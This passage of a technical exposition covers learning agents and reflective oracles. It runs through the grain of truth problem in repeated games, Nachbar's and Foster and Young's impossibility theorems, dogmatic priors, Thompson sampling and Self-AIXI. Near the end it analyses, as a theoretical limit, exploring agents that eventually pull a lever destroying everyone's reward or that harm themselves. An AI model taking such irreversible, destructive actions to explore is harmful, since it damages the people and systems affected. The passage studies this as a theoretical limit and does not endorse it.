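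Kusum uses the same idea to build a predictor ξ̂ from which a program can recover the whole class. The predictor stores the other hypotheses' forecasts in its own forecasts after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. Each pair of a hypothesis and a history has a number n. If the hypothesis forecasts a 1 with probability p after that history, ξ̂ forecasts a 1 with probability (1 + p)/3 after n − 1 ones followed by a zero. To recover p, a program multiplies this forecast by 3 and subtracts 1, so a forecast of 0.6 means that p is 0.8.

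These changes do little harm to prediction. Any sequence passes through at most one of the special histories, the one that ends with its first zero, so ξ̂ differs from ξ in at most one forecast along it. The changed forecast gives each bit a probability of at least 1/3, so ξ̂ gives every string at least a third of the probability that ξ gives it. ξ̂ still dominates the whole class and belongs to it.

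A program may need to consult forecasts for histories that never occur, so someone with only the forecasts along one actual sequence could not recover the class this way. Kusum leaves open whether the original predictor ξ also has this property and whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it.

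## A repeated game between players who must learn each other's strategies

The agents that played matching pennies met once and knew each other's code. Players who meet repeatedly may know nothing about each other's plans at first, but each can learn from what the others do. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that this learning leads to equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others use. Such beliefs are hard to find because the others are learning too, so their strategies depend on their own beliefs.

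### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

The players repeat the same game forever and see everyone's actions after each round. A strategy gives the probability of each action after each history. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the other players'. It starts with separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy, updates them by Bayes's rule, and plays a best reply to them. A payoff k rounds from now has weight γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

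A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive weight to the opponents' true strategies. Suppose player 2 follows a fixed pattern of heads and tails. Player 1 gives this strategy weight 0.001 and gives weight 0.999 to the hypothesis that player 2 tosses a fair coin each round. The true strategy gives the first ten actions probability 1, while the coin gives them probability 1/1024. After ten rounds, player 1 gives the true strategy a weight of about 0.51, and after twenty rounds more than 0.999.

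The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, absolute continuity, which requires each player to give positive probability to every event that has a positive probability of happening. Under either condition, the players' forecasts of future play become accurate. Then, for every ε > 0, play closely resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game from some round on.

The resemblance to an equilibrium covers only what the players actually do. Two players might defect forever because each wrongly believes that the other would never reward cooperation. They never test this belief, so they never correct it. Their actions are the same as in an equilibrium where each would defect whatever the other did.

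### A class that contains its own best replies

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about which strategies in the class the other players use. A class containing only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium meets the best-reply condition, but it leaves the players nothing to learn.

The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but no belief can give positive weight to every strategy in it. For any belief about a player with two actions, some strategy always takes the action that is less likely under that belief. The belief gives the first n actions of this strategy a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it does not dominate the strategy.

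Wyeth and colleagues describe a small class from Kalai and Lehrer that does work, made up of grim-trigger strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategy gₜ cooperates for the first t rounds and then defects, but if either player defects earlier, it defects from the next round on. The class contains g₀, g₁, g₂ and so on, as well as g∞, which never defects first.

Suppose a player believes that its opponent uses some strategy in this class. After any defection, the opponent will keep defecting, so the player should defect too. Until then, both players have always cooperated, so the player only has to decide when to defect first. Each choice is a grim-trigger strategy, so the class contains a best reply to any such belief.

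For example, take the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2/3 and mutual defection gives each 1/3. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to be using g₃ or g∞. Player 1 could use g₂, which defects in round 3, one round before g₃ would. Counting from round 3, this gives a total discounted payoff of 4. Using g∞ gives 6.67 against g∞ and 3.37 against g₃, an average of 5.02, so player 1 should use g∞. If player 1 thought player 2 had less than about a 0.19 probability of using g∞, g₂ would be better.

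If both players assign positive probability to every strategy in the class, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Either both cooperate forever, or both defect forever from some round on.

### Why adding tit for tat breaks the class

Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's previous action. To see why, suppose player 1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to be using g₃ or tit for tat, and γ is still 0.9.

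As long as player 1 cooperates, both strategies cooperate in rounds 1 to 3. In round 4, g₃ defects and tit for tat cooperates, but player 1 has to act before seeing which strategy player 2 uses. Cooperating in round 4 lowers player 1's payoff in that round by 1/3. It raises the round 5 payoff by 2/3 if player 2 uses tit for tat and by nothing otherwise, which is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.3 in round 4. Since 0.3 is less than 1/3, player 1 should defect.

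After round 4, player 1 knows which strategy it faces. If it is tit for tat, player 1 gives up 1/3 by cooperating and gets 0.6 in return, so it should cooperate from round 5 on. If it is g₃, player 1 should keep defecting.

This best reply is outside the enlarged class, because a grim trigger never cooperates after a defection and tit for tat never defects first. If player 2's beliefs covered only the enlarged class, player 2 would have thought player 1's return to cooperation impossible. We could add the new strategy to the class, but beliefs about the larger class could again have best replies outside it. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it learns about.

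### The class of reflective-oracle-computable strategies

According to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial solution to the grain of truth problem. That solution fixes a reflective oracle and includes every strategy that a machine with access to the oracle can carry out. The machine reads the history and outputs the next action, and the oracle completes the machine's output probabilities as before. The class includes all ordinary computable strategies, such as the grim triggers and tit for tat.

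Two theorems show that the class contains best replies to its own strategies. By Theorem 20, the class contains a strategy ζ that dominates every other strategy in it. ζ is built like the dominant predictor ξ in the last section, with actions in place of bits. If a player uses ζ to forecast each opponent's actions, its beliefs contain a grain of truth about any opponent in the class.

By Theorem 18, the class contains a best reply to any environment that a machine with the oracle can calculate to any accuracy. Here the environment consists of the known game and opponents who play ζ. The proof extends the one-call agent to many rounds:

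1. The value of an action is the expected discounted payoff from taking it now and playing optimally afterwards. To estimate this value, a machine considers every possible sequence of actions over the next m rounds, using the forecasts from ζ.
2. Ignoring later rounds causes only a small error, because they have little weight. If γ is 0.9, the rounds after the next 44 have less than 1% of the total weight.
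3. The player then chooses between the two actions with one oracle call that compares their values, which also settles exact ties.

The resulting strategy is a best reply to ζ and belongs to the class, so ζ dominates it. If every player forecasts with ζ and uses this best reply, every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others. Kalai and Lehrer's result then implies Theorem 21, which states that in any computable repeated game, for every ε > 0, play eventually resembles an ε-Nash equilibrium with probability 1.

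The players do not have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium they approach or give a time by which they will be close to it.

### What the 2016 paper proved

Leike and colleagues had already published much of this solution in 2016. They proved that the reflective class contains an optimal strategy for each of its environments, a result that Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor had stated without proof in 2015. They also showed that a Bayesian mixture over these environments belongs to the same class. An agent that uses this mixture as its beliefs therefore has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other agents of the same kind.

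The paper also covered players who know the game and each other's strategies. They can all use optimal strategies from the class, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply even after histories that never occur.

The 2016 paper stated that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" convergence for players who must learn each other's strategies in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, say that the paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the class of strategies that the result requires. Kalai and Lehrer require separate beliefs about each opponent, but the 2016 mixture was over whole environments, each of which combined the game with all the opponents. The 2025 paper provides the separate beliefs using ζ and checks the theorem's conditions.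 It also corrects the 2016 claim that each agent must know that the others are Bayesian.

### Repeated matching pennies

Suppose two players who forecast with ζ play matching pennies in every round. They end up choosing each action with probability close to 1/2, even though a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, because it should take the better action and can take either if they are equally good.

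To see why, suppose first that the players care only about the current round. Let f₁ and f₂ be the forecast probabilities that player 1 and player 2 will play heads. Eventually, both forecasts will be within 0.1 of the true probabilities.

If f₂ is above 1/2, player 1 plays heads with certainty, so f₁ must be at least 0.9. Player 2 then plays tails with certainty, so f₂ must be at most 0.1, which contradicts the assumption. As in the single game, the other cases lead to contradictions in the same way, so both forecasts must be exactly 1/2. From some round on, both players are always indifferent between heads and tails, and the oracle's random answers determine what they play.

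The true probabilities may still differ slightly from 1/2. Suppose player 1's forecast gives weight 0.9 to player 2's actual strategy, and the other strategies in the mixture play heads with probability 0.7 on average. The forecast is exactly 1/2 only if player 2 plays heads with probability (0.5 − 0.07)/0.9, or about 0.478. As player 1's forecasts become more accurate, player 2's probability approaches 1/2.

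A player could instead always play heads when the actions are equally good. This would also be a best reply, but no machine with the oracle can do this in general, because none can recognise every exact tie. If the class contained a deterministic best reply for player 1, player 2 would learn to predict it and win almost every round. Player 1 would then learn to predict player 2's moves, and would no longer be playing a best reply. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal strategies always exist but usually lie outside the class.

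### How much discounting matters

Wyeth and colleagues conclude that the players approach fair coin tosses when γ is close to 0. They need an assumption like this to pass from the repeated game to a single round, because patient players can have equilibria that do not exist in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who use g∞ cooperate forever, which is an equilibrium if γ is at least 1/2.

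Matching pennies does not have this problem, at least when both players have the same discount factor. If we scale total payoffs so that earning x in every round is worth x, each player can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/2 by always tossing a fair coin. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each must therefore expect at least 1/2 − ε, and because the payoffs add up to 1, neither can expect more than 1/2 + ε.

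Suppose player 2 plays heads with probability s₂ in the current round. Player 1 could take the better action now and toss a fair coin in every later round, which would be worth

1/2 + (1 − γ)|s₂ − 1/2|.

This can exceed player 1's expected payoff by at most ε, so

|s₂ − 1/2| ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

The distance between s₂ and 1/2 is at most about 2ε when γ is near 0, 20ε when γ is 0.9, and 200ε when γ is 0.99, so a given ε guarantees less about each round when the players are more patient. But Theorem 21 holds for every ε > 0, so the players still approach fair coin tosses for any fixed γ below 1.

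### Nachbar's impossibility theorems

Several results had suggested that no rich class could solve the grain of truth problem. In Nachbar's introductory example, each player believes that the other repeatedly tosses a coin of unknown bias. This amounts to fictitious play, in which a player treats the frequencies of an opponent's past actions as a forecast.

Suppose two such players play matching pennies, start with all biases equally likely, and choose heads when indifferent. In the first four rounds, player 1 plays heads, heads, heads, tails, and player 2 plays heads, tails, tails, tails. Player 2 now thinks player 1 will play heads with probability 2/3, but player 1 is certain to play tails. Each player believes the other ignores history, although its own actions depend on history. Nachbar remarks that it is as though each were certain of being more sophisticated than the other.

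Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, and Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, showed that this conflict is common. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise the results, no class can meet all four of these conditions in a large family of games:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy in the class, such as renaming its actions, give another strategy in the class.
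- **Purity:** for some fixed ε > 0, every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which takes only actions that the randomising strategy takes with probability above ε.
- **Consistency:** the class always contains an ε-best response for each player.

The family includes matching pennies but not the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better in a single round. The theorems therefore do not rule out the grim-trigger class.

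The argument depends on what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Suppose player 1's best reply in matching pennies randomises. Purity provides a deterministic counterpart, which is also a best reply because it takes only actions that the original might take. Caution and symmetry then provide a strategy for player 2 that always chooses the opposite side from this counterpart. Learnability means that player 1 would learn to predict player 2's actions and see that the counterpart always loses, so the counterpart cannot have been a best reply.

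The class of reflective-oracle-computable strategies meets every condition except purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues list all the machines as T₁, T₂, T₃, … and define a strategy π that, in round t, queries the oracle about Tₜ with the current history and threshold 1/2, then plays the opposite of the answer.

If Tₜ is deterministic, the oracle gives with certainty the action that Tₜ would take in round t, and π takes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each has a round in which it takes an action that π takes with probability 0, and none of them can be π's deterministic counterpart.

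π is on the list too. In the round where it queries the oracle about itself, it behaves like the machine M and tosses a fair coin, so it is not deterministic.

Coin flips alone do not avoid the conflict. Nachbar proved in 1997 that the class of strategies that ordinary Turing machines can compute with access to randomisation is inconsistent when the discount factor is close to 0. The oracle adds random answers that the players can still forecast correctly.

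Nachbar concludes that if players can learn, consistency requires building some kind of equilibrium assumption into their beliefs. With reflective oracles, the assumption is that all players share one oracle. This is much weaker than assuming a particular equilibrium, because the players can still learn about every strategy in the class, but it still coordinates their beliefs before play begins.

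There may be other ways around the conflict. Norman (2022) shows that, for convergence, players need only learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the class. This weaker form of learning is consistent in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games. *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests using infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which agents can learn with models that describe only part of their environment.

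### Payoffs with small random changes

Foster and Young (2001) raise a different difficulty in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Players in repeated matching pennies randomise only when their two actions have exactly equal values, which seems unlikely if their payoffs are slightly irregular.

In Foster and Young's example, the prize in matching pennies is an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides the players choose. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

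Suppose player 2 cares only about the current round and, after ten rounds, forecasts that player 1 will play heads with probability 0.127. Player 2 is indifferent only if its tastes make 0.127 exactly the break-even probability, and the chance of that is 0 if we draw those tastes from a continuous distribution. There are only countably many finite histories, and each gives one forecast, so the probability that player 2 is ever indifferent is also 0. Both players therefore always choose a definite action, and at least one must have made a bad forecast.

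Foster and Young prove a more general theorem that also covers patient players, even if their discount factors differ. They take any finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives positive probability to every action, and before play begins they change each payoff by a small random amount drawn from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that this player's average squared forecasting error does not approach 0. The players also never settle close to a Nash equilibrium. Both results hold for any beliefs and any method of learning from the observed actions.

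The proof for patient players has two main steps. The first shows that if both players forecast well, neither can expect to earn much more than the equilibrium payoff. The second uses this limit to show that both players must randomise for many rounds in a row. If one were nearly certain to take a particular action, the other could exploit this and then toss a fair coin in later rounds.

A player who does this must be indifferent between playing heads in all those rounds and playing tails in all of them. Over a long enough run, the advantage of one plan over the other increases steadily with a certain combination of the player's payoffs. So the plans are equally good for at most one value of this combination, and under a continuous distribution that value has probability 0.

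### How far the oracle answers Foster and Young

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, because the class is countable. They add that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal because it has freedom in how it completes machines that do not halt.

Only the point about countability avoids Foster and Young's theorem, because the theorem applies to any beliefs, including ζ. If we fix the oracle and then draw payoffs from a continuous distribution, almost certainly no machine with this oracle can compute them. The class is then not guaranteed to contain the players' exact best replies, and the theorem implies that ζ fails.

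We could instead choose the oracle after drawing the payoffs, since for any list of digits there is a reflective oracle that encodes it. But the players' shared forecasts could then depend on information that Foster and Young assume only one player has.

The point about exact equality explains how convergence is possible when the payoffs are computable. Suppose we choose each payoff at random, but with only nine decimal places. Theorem 21 still applies to every combination of payoffs, with the same ζ. Whenever the players settle into mixed play, their two actions must have exactly equal values, though the forecasts that make them equal differ between combinations. The oracle can produce this equality without machines that fail to halt. In the earlier example, playing heads with probability 0.478 made the forecast exactly 1/2.

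Theorem 21 holds for every reflective oracle, so this exactness does not depend on which one is used. The definition of a reflective oracle requires its answers to be consistent in every such case. Small errors in the oracle's answer probabilities would do little harm, since each player would still randomise in nearly the right proportions. A player that instead estimated the two values and took the action that seemed slightly better would never randomise, so its behaviour would be very different.

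Restricting payoffs to computable numbers may seem artificial, but a payoff with infinitely many random digits is artificial too. Countability also arises without oracles. Yaw Nyarko's *The Truth is in the Eye of the Beholder* notes that, in one way of modelling players' private information, Kalai and Lehrer's assumptions always imply that there are only countably many types of player.

Learning is slower when an opponent's payoffs have more digits. Four payoffs with 100 random digits each take about 1,329 bits to describe. With weights that favour short programs, this adds about 460 to the bound on the expected sum of squared forecasting errors. The bound grows without limit as the number of digits increases.

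A player with uncomputable payoffs could also round them to nine decimal places and play a best reply to the rounded values. The player would lose at most a billionth of a unit per round on average, and their strategy would again belong to the class. Foster and Young's result therefore depends on players optimising exactly. But Nachbar's later theorem also covers players who randomise and accept slightly less than the best payoff, so rounding would not exempt a class that met his other conditions.

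## Players who know neither the game nor that others are in it

In the repeated games above, each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's actions and faces the same game in every round. Wyeth and colleagues also consider players who start with none of this knowledge. In each round, a player takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far, so one action can affect all later rounds. The player does not know the rules or how many others are playing, and it sees their actions only if its observations include them.

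To one player, the game and the other players' strategies form a single environment that returns a percept after each action. The player gives positive weight to every environment that a machine with the reflective oracle can generate. Some of these environments contain other players, including players who coordinate with each other, and some contain none. A grain of truth now means that the player gives positive weight to its actual environment. A grain of truth was enough for Bayesian players to approach equilibrium in a known repeated game, but it is not enough here.

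### A room with a locked door

Suppose a player is in a room where it receives a reward of 1/2 in every round. It can leave through a door that locks behind it. The player considers two environments, with weights 0.4 and 0.6. Outside the room, the first gives a reward of 1 in every round and the second gives 0.

If we scale values so that receiving x in every round is worth x, staying is worth 0.5 and leaving is worth 0.4, so the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay. Both environments predict the same rewards inside the room, so staying provides no evidence about which is true. The weights remain at 0.4 and 0.6, and the player stays forever. If the outside pays 1, the player receives 0.5 less in every round than it would outside, even though it gave the true environment a weight of 0.4.

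The player would try the door if it did not lock. Suppose the player could return after one round, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the reward outside were 0, the player would lose only one round's reward, and leaving would be worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. On average, leaving would be worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.67, which is more than the 0.5 from staying. The player would leave for any weight on the good environment above about 0.09, compared with 0.5 when the door locks.

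### Dogmatic priors

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can happen even when a player's beliefs cover every environment in AIXI's class. Let ξ be a mixture of all these environments and π any computable strategy. Let ν be an environment that behaves like ξ while the player follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the player departs from π. The new beliefs give ν weight 1/2 and ξ weight ε/2.

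While the player follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so their shares of the total weight stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Departing from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 per round in ξ, so the player expects to earn at most ε/(1 + ε) per round by departing, which is less than ε. The player therefore keeps following π as long as it expects to earn more than ε per round by doing so. If ε is 0.01, the player is about 99% sure that departing would earn it nothing, and it will follow any strategy π from which it expects more than 0.01 per round.

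Leike and Hutter call these beliefs a dogmatic prior. An unusual choice of universal machine is enough to produce one. In Solomonoff induction, a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of errors, because the data don't depend on what the predictor believes. But an agent's beliefs affect which data it sees, so it may never correct them.

Leike and colleagues apply this to matching pennies between players with a reflective oracle. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds. Player 1 could win every round by always playing heads, and player 2 could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads. But neither knows that the game is matching pennies, and with suitable dogmatic priors, each expects never to receive anything again if it changes its strategy. Both players' priors contain a grain of truth,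 but their play never approaches an equilibrium.

Players who knew the rules could not hold these beliefs, because they would know that tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent. The two players who defected forever were wrong only about each other's strategies, so their actions could still match an equilibrium in which those beliefs were true. If a player is wrong about the rules, no change in the opponents' strategies can make its belief true.

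### The good enough effect

A more reasonable prior does not solve the problem. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's average shortfall from optimal play would tend to zero in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau refuted this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*.

Leike (2016) gives a short proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* for any prior over a class that contains all computable environments, as the reflective class does. Let μ be an environment with a safe action that always gives reward 1/2 and an exploring action. Exploring in round t leads to enough rounds with reward 0 that the player's whole discounted future is worth at most 1/t.

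1. Suppose a Bayes-optimal player explores infinitely often in μ. Its true value when it explores is at most 1/t, which approaches 0.
2. A Bayesian player's forecasts of its own rewards become accurate, so the value it expects at these times also approaches 0.
3. The player gives μ some positive weight w, which never falls below its starting value because μ is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly. By the player's own beliefs, the safe action is therefore always worth at least w/2. This contradicts step 2, because the player would not explore when it expected less than that.

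The player must therefore stop exploring after some round t₀. A second environment could behave like μ up to t₀ and then give a reward of 1 every time the player explores. The player sees the same history in both environments, so it never discovers these rewards and loses 1/2 in every later round. Orseau called this the "good enough effect".

### Thompson sampling

A player can keep exploring if it sometimes acts on hypotheses that it considers unlikely. William Thompson proposed a method for this in 1933, for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, extend it to any countable class of environments. The player repeats three steps:

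1. Draw an environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
2. Follow an optimal strategy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. Update the weights using everything observed so far, and return to step 1.

An effective horizon is the number of rounds after which at most a fraction ε of the discounted weight remains. If γ is 0.9, it is 22 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 44 rounds for ε = 0.01. The player gradually lowers ε towards 0, so it draws an environment less and less often. It commits to each environment for a full horizon because some rewards appear only after many exploratory actions in a row. If it drew again every round, it would usually stop exploring before it reached them.

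In the room with the locked door, the player has a 0.4 chance of drawing the environment with the good outside, and if it does, it leaves. Otherwise it stays for one horizon, learns nothing, and draws again with the same probabilities. The chance that it is still in the room after ten draws is about 0.6%.

Leike explains why this is enough exploration by dividing the hypotheses into three groups:

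- For some hypotheses, the optimal strategy also does well in the true environment, so acting on them costs little.
- Other hypotheses promise more than the true environment can provide. When the player acts on one, its rewards are lower than predicted, and the hypothesis loses weight.
- The rest promise too little. Acting on one may reveal nothing, as when the player stays in the room. But when the player acts on a hypothesis from the first group, its rewards are better than these hypotheses predict, so they lose weight.

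The true environment is in the first group and its weight does not approach 0, so the player keeps drawing from that group.

This argument works for deterministic environments. When rewards are random, bad luck can be mistaken for evidence, so the general proof works differently. The weights eventually settle, and the hypotheses that keep significant weight give nearly the same predictions about what happens when the player uses Thompson sampling. Since the player might follow the optimal strategy for any of these hypotheses, their predictions must also be nearly the same for each of those strategies.

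Let μ be the true environment and ρ the one the player draws. Let a be an optimal strategy for μ and b an optimal strategy for ρ, and write V_μ(a) for the value of a in μ. Then, with high probability,

V_μ(a) ≈ V_ρ(a) ≤ V_ρ(b) ≈ V_μ(b).

The approximations follow from the agreement between the hypotheses, and the inequality holds because b is optimal for ρ. The player's strategy b is therefore almost as good in the true environment as the best strategy.

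### What "asymptotically optimal in mean" means

After any history, we can compare the value of continuing with the player's strategy to the best value still available. A strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected difference approaches 0 in every environment in the class. Because the difference always lies between 0 and 1, this holds exactly when, for every ε > 0, the probability that the difference exceeds ε approaches 0.

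The player may still make mistakes forever, as long as they become less likely. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe an environment where a safe action always pays 1/2, but the player also considers it possible, for each k, that a path to a higher reward opens after round k. No finite history can rule out all these hypotheses, so Thompson sampling keeps testing them. If γ is 0.9, each test includes a moment when the player's strategy is worth at least 0.045 less than turning back. With probability 1 this happens infinitely often, although the probability that it happens in a given round approaches 0 as the rounds go on.

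### Typed reflective oracles

Thompson sampling in games requires players and their environments to be able to consult the same oracle. A player's machine outputs actions, and an environment's machine outputs percepts. If a machine sometimes fails to halt, the oracle must assign the missing probability to the kind of output that machine produces. If the oracle treated actions and percepts as one set, it could assign some of a player's missing probability to percepts, and the probabilities of the player's actions would then add up to less than 1.

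Separate oracles for actions and percepts would not work, because each oracle is by definition correct only about machines that call it. A player has to query an oracle about its environment, which contains other players who query an oracle about their own environments. The right answers about actions therefore depend on the answers about percepts, and vice versa.

Wyeth and colleagues instead use a typed reflective oracle, a single oracle that gives each machine one completed distribution over actions and another over percepts, each adding up to 1. A "type" here is a set of symbols, whereas a "kind", as used earlier, is all the machines with access to the same oracle. A player and its environment have different output types but are machines of the same kind.

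Suppose the actions are heads and tails, and the percepts are win and lose. A machine outputs "heads" with probability 0.5, "tails" with probability 0.2 and "win" with probability 0.1, and it runs forever with probability 0.2. An output of the wrong type counts as a failure to halt.

| Completed as | Missing probability | Possible completed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A player | 0.3 | Heads 0.5 to 0.8, tails 0.2 to 0.5 |
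| An environment | 0.9 | Win 0.1 to 1, lose 0 to 0.9 |

The symbol named in each query determines which distribution the query is about. The only change needed in the existence proof is that the function eval now gives each machine a distribution for each type. The same method covers players with different sets of actions. The 2016 paper encoded actions and percepts as strings of bits, so it could use an oracle for binary outputs.

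Because every machine now has a completed distribution over percepts, a program can list all the environments in the reflective class. A player can then assign a weight to each one.

### Convergence in unknown games

Wyeth and colleagues combine these pieces in four theorems. A strategy is an ε-best response if no other strategy would increase the player's expected value from the current history by ε or more, given the other players' strategies.

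- **Theorem 24:** Suppose the game and all the strategies are reflective-oracle-computable, and each strategy is asymptotically optimal in mean for the reflective class of environments. Then for every ε > 0 and every player, the probability that the player's strategy is an ε-best response approaches 1.
- **Theorem 25:** If a machine with the oracle can estimate the game's probabilities to any accuracy, and a player's opponents use reflective-oracle-computable strategies, then that player's environment belongs to the reflective class.
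- **Theorem 26:** Thompson sampling over this class is reflective-oracle-computable if the prior weights add up to 1, the weights can be estimated to any accuracy, and so can the total discounted weight of all future rounds.
- **Theorem 27:** There are limit-computable strategies for which the conclusion of Theorem 24 holds in every computable game.

The proof of Theorem 24 treats each player separately. Because the player's environment belongs to the class, a strategy that is asymptotically optimal in mean becomes nearly optimal there, whatever the other players' goals. Theorem 26 shows that players who use Thompson sampling can be part of such environments. With finitely many players, the probability that all their strategies are ε-best responses at the same time also approaches 1. When they all are, the strategies form an ε-Nash equilibrium.

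A strategy in this theory gives action probabilities based only on the history, so it cannot store the environment drawn in step 1. Wyeth and colleagues solve this by calculating how likely each environment is to have been the last one drawn, given the player's actions since then. In the room, for example, a player that has just left must have drawn the environment with the good outside.

The prior weights must add up to 1. Otherwise, as with rejection sampling, a draw might never finish, and the player would stop acting. The machine Q, which completed its own forecasts, does not solve this problem because Thompson sampling also needs the separate weights. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but the results might not add up to 1. For instance, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 could both become 1. One prior that works gives the nth machine on the list a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

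Theorem 27 follows by using a limit-computable oracle. Wyeth and colleagues do not write out the search for typed oracles. That search would have to check that the crossover points add up to 1 for each type.

### Traps and the cost of exploring

None of these theorems gives a rate of convergence, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think one is probably impossible for such a large class of environments. The equilibrium may also be bad for everyone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the conclusion of Theorem 24 is compatible with both players defecting forever. The equilibrium also does not have to be subgame perfect, because players do not learn what would happen after actions they never take.

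The theorems also do not guarantee that players avoid harm while they learn. Suppose players normally receive at most 1/2 per round, but any of them can pull a lever that reduces everyone's reward to 0 forever. For each player, some hypothesis agrees with the true environment until someone pulls the lever, then predicts a reward of 1 in every round. No observation counts against this hypothesis beforehand, so a player using Thompson sampling will eventually draw it and pull the lever, unless another player does so first. After that, all strategies are equally good, so the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium.

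*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, because an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying everything, every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or unable to bring about its own destruction. The theorem assumes that the agent never becomes sure of nearly maximal rewards forever, since it could then safely stop exploring.

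A player can lose a lot by exploring, even without traps. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.99, and exactly one of 100 others pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. If γ is 0.9, a Bayes-optimal player always uses the first machine and loses 1 over 100 rounds compared with the best machine. A player using Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before finding the best one, and loses about 50.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues show that the average loss per round approaches 0 if the environment is recoverable and the discounting meets certain conditions. An environment is recoverable if a player who switches to optimal play after any number of bad rounds can expect almost as much from then on as if it had played optimally from the start, with the difference approaching 0 over time. With a fixed discount factor, the effective horizon never grows, so recovery must become faster and faster. Even an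 environment with finitely many states, in which the player can always get from any state to any other, may then fail to be recoverable.

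## An agent that predicts its own actions

Players in an unknown game start out uncertain about the rules and about each other, but each can still work out its own plan. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is also uncertain about its own strategy. It learns to predict its own actions from its past behaviour and uses these predictions in place of a plan.

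To value an action, AIXI works out the best thing to do after every possible continuation. Self-AIXI instead keeps two models. A mixture of environments, ξ, forecasts percepts, and a mixture of strategies, ζ, forecasts the agent's own actions. In each round, the agent

1. imagines taking each available action, with ξ generating the percepts that follow and ζ generating its later actions;
2. calculates the expected discounted reward for each action and takes the best one;
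3. updates ζ on the action it took and ξ on the percept it received.

The agent optimises only its current action. But its choices become part of the history, so ζ can learn to predict them. The agent then values each action assuming that it will keep choosing well. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* compares this with MuZero, a game-playing program that trains a network to predict the results of its own searches. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since they do not know which strategy they will follow.

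### A class of strategies that contains the agent

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's under certain assumptions. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's own strategy belongs to the class that ζ covers, but they did not construct a class with this property. As with best replies in repeated games, adding the missing strategy to the class may not work, because the strategy depends on the class.

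Wyeth and colleagues solve this with the class of reflective-oracle-computable strategies, in two theorems:

- **Theorem 30:** Suppose ξ dominates some class of environments, and a program can estimate ξ's forecasts to any accuracy. Then the class of strategies contains a dominant mixture ζ and a Self-AIXI strategy for ζ and ξ.
- **Theorem 31:** Suppose strategies and environments share one typed reflective oracle, and ζ and ξ are dominant members of the two reflective classes. Then the class of strategies again contains a Self-AIXI strategy for ζ and ξ.

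The second theorem is more useful because no program can list all the environments whose forecasts a program can estimate. The first theorem therefore does not supply a ξ that covers them all.

Both proofs reuse the method for finding best responses in repeated games and use ζ and ξ for the forecasts. ζ covers every strategy in the class before Self-AIXI is defined, so there is no circularity. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* independently reached a similar result.

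These theorems show that Self-AIXI can have a grain of truth about itself, but they do not show that it behaves well. The convergence argument also requires Self-AIXI to be "reasonable off-policy", a condition on its behaviour after actions it would not normally take. Wyeth and colleagues set this condition aside and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of strategies and environments.

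### A correct self-model that leads to a bad choice

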